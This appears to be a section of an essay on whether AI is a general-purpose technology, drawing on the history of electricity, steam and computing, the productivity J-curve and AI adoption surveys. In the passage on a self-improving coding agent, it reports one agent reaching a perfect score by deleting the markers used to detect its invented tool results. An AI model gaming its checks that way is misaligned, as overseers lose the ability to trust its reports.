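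A government could solve the problem by becoming a customer. If its purchases brought the developer another $5 million in profit, the improvement would go ahead. The American armed forces and space programme did this for integrated circuits, buying most of the early chips when few other customers could afford them. Ruttan (2008) uses the theory to argue that public investment in general-purpose technologies is necessary for sustained growth. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because private arrangements sometimes work and officials may not be able to tell an improvement worth $14 million from one worth $9 million.

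### What the technology is in the case of AI

Economists and AI researchers apply the term "general-purpose technology" to different things. Syverson (2026) calls AI as a whole "plausibly the newest general purpose technology". *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Others mean language models in particular.

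Machine learning is the broadest candidate. It includes the systems that choose advertisements and detect card fraud, which companies used long before chatbots. But the idea that software can learn from data may be too abstract to count as a technology. Bekar and colleagues distinguish technologies from "general purpose principles", which people use to develop technologies. For example, mechanical advantage is a principle, while knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology.

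A large model is more specific and its improvement is easy to document, but most uses that would make it economically important also need tools, data and a scaffold.

The model with its scaffold fits best, if the term covers the knowledge of how to build and run such systems. Bekar and colleagues take this approach to electricity, arguing that no single device was the critical invention, because commercial power needed dynamos, transformers and transmission lines, among other things.

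One must still decide where the core technology ends and complementary invention begins. A scaffold that can run any command belongs to the core, since thousands of unrelated firms can use it. The accounting firm's test for late-evening invoices is a complementary invention, because it is useful only for that program. Some techniques move between the two categories, as when step-by-step reasoning became part of the core after developers trained it into their models.

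### Tasks with and without added software

Tyna Eloundou and others estimated how much software added to language models might matter in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). The title is a pun on OpenAI's GPT models and economists' abbreviation for general-purpose technologies. Human raters and GPT-4 judged tasks from a US government database of occupations. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality.

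About 15% of American workers' tasks were exposed to a language model alone. The share rose to between 47% and 56% with software built on top of the model, so around 70% of the exposed tasks depended on that software.

This is evidence that the technology could be widely used, and it suggests that most of that use would depend on complementary inventions. But the raters often had to imagine software that did not exist yet, so the larger figure is a forecast of what people would invent. A task can also count as exposed even if nobody finds it worthwhile to build the software. And because the tasks came from existing jobs, the study could not count entirely new products or ways of organising work.

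*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compares the predictions with what people did, using 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. It scores each occupation by whether people used the chatbot for that occupation's activities, how often the chatbot completed the task and how much of the activity it could handle.

The scores correlated at 0.73 with the earlier predictions, so the predictions account for about half of the variation between occupations. The predictions underestimated how useful AI would be for some information work, including proofreading and software development. Use also became more varied. Three quarters of what users wanted to do fell into 20 kinds of activity in the first month and 28 in the last.

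However, Copilot was a free, general chatbot, and many of these conversations may have been unrelated to work. They are better evidence about what people can do with a chatbot than about the specialised software that Eloundou and others had in mind.

### Bresnahan's doubts about the path

Bresnahan has been more cautious about AI than many people who use the term he helped define. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he argues that the early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow. They occurred where companies did not first need a "digital transformation", meaning a reorganisation of their work around computers and data. Every path he identifies towards general use requires such a transformation.

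At an August 2024 conference, transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan described AI use as "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He said that a couple of dozen companies, including Google and Meta, had very impressive applications, but that about 6% of American companies had an AI application their management knew about. In the rest, someone might be experimenting with a language model. He concluded that AI was so far basically a continuation of the computer revolution.

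These doubts are mainly about users, not models. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, interprets Bresnahan as saying that the bottleneck is "co-invention", the work of adapting a technology to a particular use. In Castellacci's example, the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it access to 200,000 pages about past software migrations. Coding errors reportedly fell by half. Competitors can buy the same assistant but don't have KPMG's archive.

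The economist Carol Corrado similarly argued at the 2024 conference that firms can copy an AI technique almost for free, but when an application depends on private data, each competitor has to collect its own. Successful applications may therefore spread slowly even when the model behind them is available to everyone.

Coding agents have improved greatly since 2024, and they could weaken part of Bresnahan's argument by making the added software much cheaper to write. A firm would still need usable records and someone who understands its work well enough to decide what to build. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin found in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (2025) that small adaptations of a technology are widespread, and that novel ones are rare but create the most value. Cheaper programming will probably increase the number of small adaptations first.

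### Whether the concept is useful

Bekar and colleagues defend the concept of a general-purpose technology but replace the usual criteria with six characteristics. Such a technology develops together with the technologies that support it, makes many other inventions possible, and contributes to some that transform the economy, politics or society. It also has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude.

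Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave faster economic growth out of their definition of a general-purpose technology. They count lasers, which are used in places from hospitals to shops, as a general-purpose technology, although lasers caused little disruption because they fitted into the existing economy. If growth were part of the definition, economists could not ask when such technologies cause growth.

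The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the concept of a general-purpose technology helps at all. In a 2011 book that Bekar and colleagues quote, Field points out that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly affected productivity. Bekar and colleagues reply that pens do not qualify because they have close substitutes, and that the theory allows for important inventions that are not general-purpose. This answers the pen example, but a historian who wants to know which inventions made people richer still has to study each one separately.

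Field also questions whether steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to share a category. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found important differences between electricity and information technology. Electricity was adopted more broadly, while information technology seemed more revolutionary. Bekar and colleagues answer that all categories ignore differences. For example, economists group very different firms as monopolies because this helps them study how firms behave.

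That defence depends on the category being similarly useful for predictions, and its record is mixed. Several early models predicted that productivity growth would slow after a general-purpose technology arrived and then surge. But *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* found no general productivity boost as electricity spread through manufacturing in five countries. Bekar and colleagues respond that later models do not require this pattern, which makes the theory easier to reconcile with history but less informative. Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology gives us reason to expect complementary inventions to matter, but it does not tell us how large their effects will be or when they will occur.

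### What would count against a technology

Some researchers have used patents to test whether a technology is general-purpose. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found in 2004 that the later patents citing electrical inventions covered a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical ones, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues object that patents for products such as radios do not normally cite electricity as a necessary condition, and that many improvements in factory layout were never patented. The finding that electricity does not qualify probably reflects a flaw in the test.

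They go further and argue that failing to find the required characteristics can't prove that a technology lacks them, because more research might reveal them. The exception is a technology with so few uses that someone can list them all and find a substitute for each. This standard is too loose for practical purposes, since almost every new technology would remain a candidate.

A more useful test sets a time limit and specifies in advance what would count as failure. The time limit matters because the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells also seemed to have the potential, but nobody has made them efficient enough for general use. For AI, the following results would be strong evidence against it if they persisted for many years after capable systems became cheap:

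| Requirement | Evidence that AI does not meet it |
|---|---|
| Wide use | Most industries use AI only for minor tasks, while a few, such as software and advertising, account for nearly all its value |
| Continued improvement | Systems stop getting cheaper or more useful to customers, even if benchmark scores still rise |
| Complementary invention | Firms do old tasks faster but develop few new products or ways of working |
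| No close substitutes | Ordinary software or staff could do nearly all the same work at a similar cost |

AI has clearly kept improving so far, and people already use it for many kinds of work. Complementary invention is harder to judge, because a firm that saves its staff an hour a day with AI may or may not go on to reorganise their work. The same uncertainty would have applied to an early electric factory that had replaced its steam engine with one large motor but kept the central shaft.

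## What electricity, steam and computing suggest about AI

In the 1890s many American factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The largest gains from electricity came about thirty years later, after engineers had learned to design factories around it. Steam power and computing also took decades to have their greatest effects. These histories give some reason to expect a delay with AI, but they are a poor guide to its length.

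### From one large motor to many small ones

As the previous section noted, machines in a steam-powered factory had to stand where a central shaft could drive them. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, adds that the shafts hung from the ceiling and turned all day, even when only one machine was in use. A broken shaft could stop a whole room.

Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. Early buyers usually connected a motor to the shafts they already had. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. During the 1890s some firms adopted "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors, and its managers could shut down one department while the others kept running. The last stage was "unit drive", in which every machine had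 its own motor and the shafts were no longer needed.

The shares in this table come from Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, and cover all the power capacity that drove factory machines:

| Year | Electric share | How factories typically used motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Less than 1% | One motor turned the old shafts |
| 1899 | 5% | Some new factories used group drive |
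| 1909 | 25% | Group drive was spreading |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive was still common |
| 1929 | 78% | Many firms had switched to unit drive |

The last figure probably overstates electricity's share of the work. With unit drive, each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.

Salesmen first promoted motors as a way to save coal. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. Unit drive brought much larger benefits. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker told colleagues that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space,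 machines and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who had chosen electricity, so it may be too favourable, but even a much smaller gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

### Why it took until the 1920s

The economist Paul David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He attributed the delay mainly to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, 2023).

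A sensible factory owner might wait to switch from steam to electricity. Suppose an old steam factory costs $80 to run for every $100 of goods it makes. An electric factory would cost $65 to run and $20 to build, or $85 in total. The owner keeps the old factory because its building costs are already spent. Once it wears out, a new steam factory would cost $80 to run and $15 to build, or $95 in total, so the owner chooses electricity. The better technology then spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or demand requires new ones.

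David stressed that architects and engineers also needed years of practice to work out the details of the new layouts in many kinds of factory. Factories needed cheap electricity too. According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, factories generated the power for 64% of their electric motor capacity themselves in 1909. By 1929 power companies supplied 64% of it.

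*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) examines total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few chance inventions.

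Electricity was one of several shared causes of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to other prices. Employers became more selective and tried harder to keep their workers. Assembly lines were also spreading, and investment was high. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes happening together.

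Britain's experience supports this view, because it caught up with the United States in its use of electric power without getting the same benefit. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms gained more because they had more experience of managing with high wages and could hire many more workers with a secondary education.

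### Steam and computing

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to growth in output per worker in Britain, and compares this with the contribution of computing and communications equipment in the United States. Each estimate combines growth in the amount of equipment per worker, weighted by that equipment's share of income, with improvement in how cheaply firms could make the equipment or supply its power.

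| Technology and period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|
| Steam, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computing, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to economic growth for the next sixty years. In 1830 it supplied no more power in Britain than water did. Early engines burned too much coal to be worthwhile in most places. For the same work, an engine from before Watt's time needed about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's needed 12.5, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts steam's peak effect about 100 years after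 Watt's engine, while Crafts's working paper puts its main effect about 80 years after.

Computing also had a reputation for disappointing results. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the Solow paradox. Output per worker in American business grew by only 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990. It grew by 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001, and computing accounted for about three quarters of the growth in that later period.

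The table makes Solow's remark less puzzling. Computing accounted for half of the slow growth before 1990, and it added more to growth than steam had in any period. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of computers so soon. In 1979, according to David and Wright, computers still provided less than 1% of the services American businesses got from their equipment.

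These estimates leave out the benefits users gain by reorganising their work, which were the most important benefits in the electric factory. They also can't show how fast the economy would have grown without the technology, because people would have invested in something else. Computing's strongest period was also short. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries.

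### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make a delay in productivity gains look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on things that national accounts mostly leave out, such as training, new procedures and better-organised data. Statisticians count the workers who do this but not what they produce, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing and too high once the investments pay off. Plotted over time, it dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

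Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving clients and instead organize the firm's records, create checks for an AI agent's work and teach their colleagues to use the agent. Their work is worth the $1 million a year it costs and creates a lasting asset. From the third year, everyone serves clients again, and the asset adds $400,000 a year to output.

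| Year | Measured output | Measured output per employee | Output including the new asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 3 and later | $10.4 million | $104,000 | $10.4 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and later rises to 4% above its starting point, but both changes are misleading. In the first two years, the employees are as productive as before, but the firm does not count some of what they make as output. In the third year, the extra $400,000 of output comes from a $2 million asset that the firm does not count among its inputs. The firm needs five years of this higher output to recover the output it gave up.

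For a whole economy, the error in measured growth depends on whether this hidden investment is growing faster than the stock it has already built up. In simplified notation, the formula that Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive is:

```
true growth − measured growth = h × s × (i − k)
```

Here h is hidden investment per dollar of measured investment, s is measured investment as a share of output, i is the growth rate of investment and k is the growth rate of the stock. Suppose firms spend three hidden dollars on AI for each measured one, and measured AI investment is 1% of output. If investment grows by 40% a year and the stock by 20%, true productivity growth is 0.6 percentage points higher than the official figure. If investment growth later slows to 10% while the stock still grows by 20%, true growth is 0.3 points lower than the official figure. The error disappears when investment and the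 stock grow at the same rate.

The effect seems to have been large for computing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed, once hidden investment in software and hardware is included. They found only a small effect for AI at that time, though it was growing.

These figures depend on how the researchers infer unrecorded investment from the stock market. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded ones. But it may also reflect a monopoly or excessive optimism, and either could explain the high share prices of technology companies.

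There is some direct evidence that firms' performance dips after they adopt AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data in which early industrial users of AI had production disruptions at first, but most later improved. Kikuchi studied 809 American financial institutions in *The Innovation Tax* (2026) and estimated that adopting generative AI lowered banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. The fall was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones, which can spread the cost of a new system over more business.

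The banking result is weaker evidence for a J-curve than it seems. Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mentioned certain AI terms, but a bank can write about AI without using it much. The result also relies on return on equity, which measures profit rather than productivity. Most importantly, a fall in profit is as consistent with a failed investment as with the start of a J-curve, and only a later rise could distinguish the two.

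### Do the gains always come late?

The most common lesson from these histories is that large gains arrive long after the invention. The delays also appear to be getting shorter, from 80 or 100 years for steam to about 40 for electricity and 25 for computing, if computing is counted from the microprocessor. If this trend continues, the delay for AI might be 10 or 15 years.

But the sequence depends on the starting dates. Computing took about 50 years if we count from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, while steam took only a decade or two if we count from the improved boilers that made high-pressure steam practical in the early 1840s. For AI, the count could start with the first research programmes of the 1950s or with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. David and Wright warn against forecasting from such comparisons. The pace of a technology depends on decisions that firms and governments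 have yet to make.

The causes of the delays are a better guide than their length. Steam engines needed better boilers, and electric motors needed new buildings, cheap power and experienced engineers. In mathematics, researchers already had most of what AI needed, including well-defined problems and software that could check proofs, and AI systems produced hundreds of significant results soon after they became capable of them. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis, however, may first need usable records, new rules on liability and staff who know when to overrule the system. The lesson therefore applies to AI where people must still put such things in place, but may not apply where they already exist.

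### Did anyone foresee the main uses?

Another common lesson is that a technology's most important uses are not the ones its inventors had in mind. Steam fits this well, because people used steam engines mainly to pump water out of mines before Watt, but railways later became their most important use. In Crafts's estimates for 1850 to 1870, when steam contributed most to growth, railways account for 0.26 of its 0.38 percentage points. Power companies first sold electricity mostly for lighting, and encouraged factories to buy motors partly because their generators were little used during the day.

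New uses also create new kinds of work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The estimate includes titles unrelated to electricity or computers, but it shows how incomplete a list of uses written in 1940 would have been.

The electric factory is a partial exception. By 1895 some engineers held what one account called "the extreme view", that every tool should have its own motor. In 1904 another predicted that even very small machines would have this arrangement, known as unit drive. They were right about the use, but it took more than fifteen years to become common, and foreseeing it was not enough to predict when industry would adopt it.

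People foresaw AI companions and automated telephone support, as an earlier section described, but were much less successful at predicting when they would arrive or what effects they would have. It is too early to know whether anyone has thought of AI's main uses yet. One test would be to compare lists of expected uses from the early 2020s with what people pay for in the 2030s. Any judgement made now would favour uses that someone had already thought of, because those are the easiest to build first.

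### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding attributes America's rise to the spread of machine tools and standardised production across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

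David and Wright's comparison of Britain and the United States supports part of this argument. Britain could electrify quickly by copying methods that American firms had spent decades developing. A country that starts late can therefore catch up in its use of a technology. But equal use did not bring equal growth, so Ding's emphasis on skills matters as much as the emphasis on diffusion.

AI is even easier to obtain than electric motors were, because a firm in almost any country can rent a leading model or download an open one. Differences in benefit should therefore come mainly from data, skills and willingness to reorganise, as Ding's theory predicts. The theory would fail if the inventor's lead grew by itself. For example, a developer that used its best model to build a better one, and kept both private, could gain a great deal without the technology spreading. Neither steam engines nor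 electric motors could help design their successors.

### The technologies that never took off

Electricity, steam and computing all eventually succeeded. Historians rarely write about technologies that disappointed people for a long time and never succeeded, so early disappointment looks like a promising sign.

Suppose 20 new technologies all seem important but have little economic effect for their first 20 years, and only four later transform the economy. A historian who studies just those four will find that each had a slow start, but a slow starter in this group has only a one in five chance of success. Weak results from AI in official statistics are therefore no evidence that a boom is coming. At most, the histories of earlier technologies show that such results don't rule one out.

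The same bias can lead people to overestimate a technology's effect on growth. Crafts found that steam never dominated British growth, even at its peak, though people remember it as the force behind the Industrial Revolution. A technology can be essential to many industries and still raise growth by less than half a percentage point a year.

### The dispute over speed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and its economic effects to take decades. They cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from adoption. Rapid progress in methods need not speed up the other two as much, because people, firms and institutions change at their own pace. Hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm have good reasons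 to be cautious.

Their critics reply that AI differs from electricity in two ways. It spreads as software, so customers do not have to wait for a motor or a power line. It can also do some of the work of adapting itself to new uses. For example, a coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a firm's records, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors.

One project shows how much less time and labor this kind of work now takes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Claude rewrote Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

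GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent on a similar scale. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that it would previously have taken a full team one or two years. The AI cost about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line.

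These projects are relevant to David's explanation for the slow spread of electricity. Companies keep outdated software because it still works and replacing it costs too much, which is also why owners kept their steam-powered factories. If AI cuts the cost of replacement by 90%, many more replacements become worthwhile.

But rewriting a program is unusually well suited to coding agents. The old version defines what the new one should do, and existing tests can check the result. Nobody had to decide what customers needed or persuade them to work differently. Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies had unusual expertise and an interest in showing what coding agents can do. The rewrites are more like replacing a steam engine very quickly than finding a new layout for the factory.

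Faster programming also has a limited effect when other work takes most of the time. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce an AI system: six for programming, six for cleaning up its records, six for a trial and six for training and approval. If AI reduces the programming to one week, and the stages still follow one another, the project takes about 18 months. That is a useful saving of a quarter, even though the programming is about 26 times faster. AI might also help with records and training, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for six months.

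### AI that improves its own scaffold

The critics' argument would be stronger if AI could also improve the systems that make it useful. Scaffolds are the clearest place to look because changing one can raise a model's score considerably without further training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The system keeps a collection of scaffolds, chooses one and has a model propose a change to it. It tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the collection if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempts at the same task.

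The gain looks less dramatic given that the starting scaffold was very simple and researchers had already done well with the same family of model. The system used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score on a similar set of tasks researchers had raised to 62% by adapting scaffolds by hand. The system may therefore have rediscovered methods that engineers already knew. That would still be useful if it worked for less familiar tasks, where nobody has yet done this work.

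The experiment also depended on an automatic score. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly because the system had to test each new version many times. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer inventing the results of tool calls. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results. A hospital has no quick and reliable score for a new way of organising its wards, and a system that improved itself against a bad score could make things worse.

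The loop also did not speed itself up without limit. The model's weights stayed the same, so the system could only make better use of what the model could already do. Newer models may find better changes, but they also tend to gain less from a new scaffold on routine programming tasks. The evidence supports only the claim that AI can now build some of its own complementary inventions when software can check them.

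### What the adoption figures show

The available surveys measure different things, so both sides can find support in them:

| Measure, 2026 | Result | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | 25% | Fast diffusion, with doubts |
| US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Slow diffusion |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | Slow diffusion |

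AI had reached a quarter of businesses four years after ChatGPT's release, according to Census Bureau data cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is quick by historical standards. Electric motors took 26 years from their first use in a factory to reach a quarter of factory power capacity. But the comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it was, because a business may count as a user even if AI does very little of its work, while the motor figure measures how much power motors could supply. AI use is also concentrated, with a share above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

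Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much people use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but fewer than a third of those used it daily. If daily users averaged one hour in eight working with AI, that time would make up only 2% of all working hours. On that measure, AI would be closer to where electric power was in the 1890s than in 1909. But counting hours of use would leave out agents that work unattended, so this measure may become less useful as agents improve.

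The profit figure, from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, is the best evidence for the slow view, mainly because it has stopped rising. If AI were quickly transforming how companies work, more of them should be noticing an effect on profit. The figure is not decisive, because under the J-curve profits suffer while firms invest, and competition can lead firms to pass the benefits on to customers. Companies also give the same answer whether AI has brought a tiny saving or a complete reorganisation, so the effect could be growing at those that already report one without changing the figure.

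New firms might spread AI faster than old ones can reorganise, because they have no old procedures to replace. Similarly, the builder of a new factory in 1920 had no shafts to remove. Esposito and Zhang found that firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. Many of these firms were restaurants and shops that owed little to computing, and the change still took twenty years. But Esposito and Zhang also cite recent studies that found the number of new businesses rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can help people start one. If those businesses survive and hire, their growth would be evidence for the fast view well before older companies changed.

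Official productivity growth will not settle the dispute soon, since a weak figure now is consistent with both views. How long organisations take to put a new capability into routine use would be more informative, especially outside software. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that hospitals, builders and accountants will still need years for each major change, however good the models become. If their critics are right, that time should shrink with each generation of models, and the share of companies reporting an effect on profit should start to rise again. Electric power rose from a quarter of factory capacity in 1909 to three quarters in 1929. If AI's share of actual work rose by a similar amount within five years, factory electrification would no longer be a useful guide to how quickly AI is adopted.
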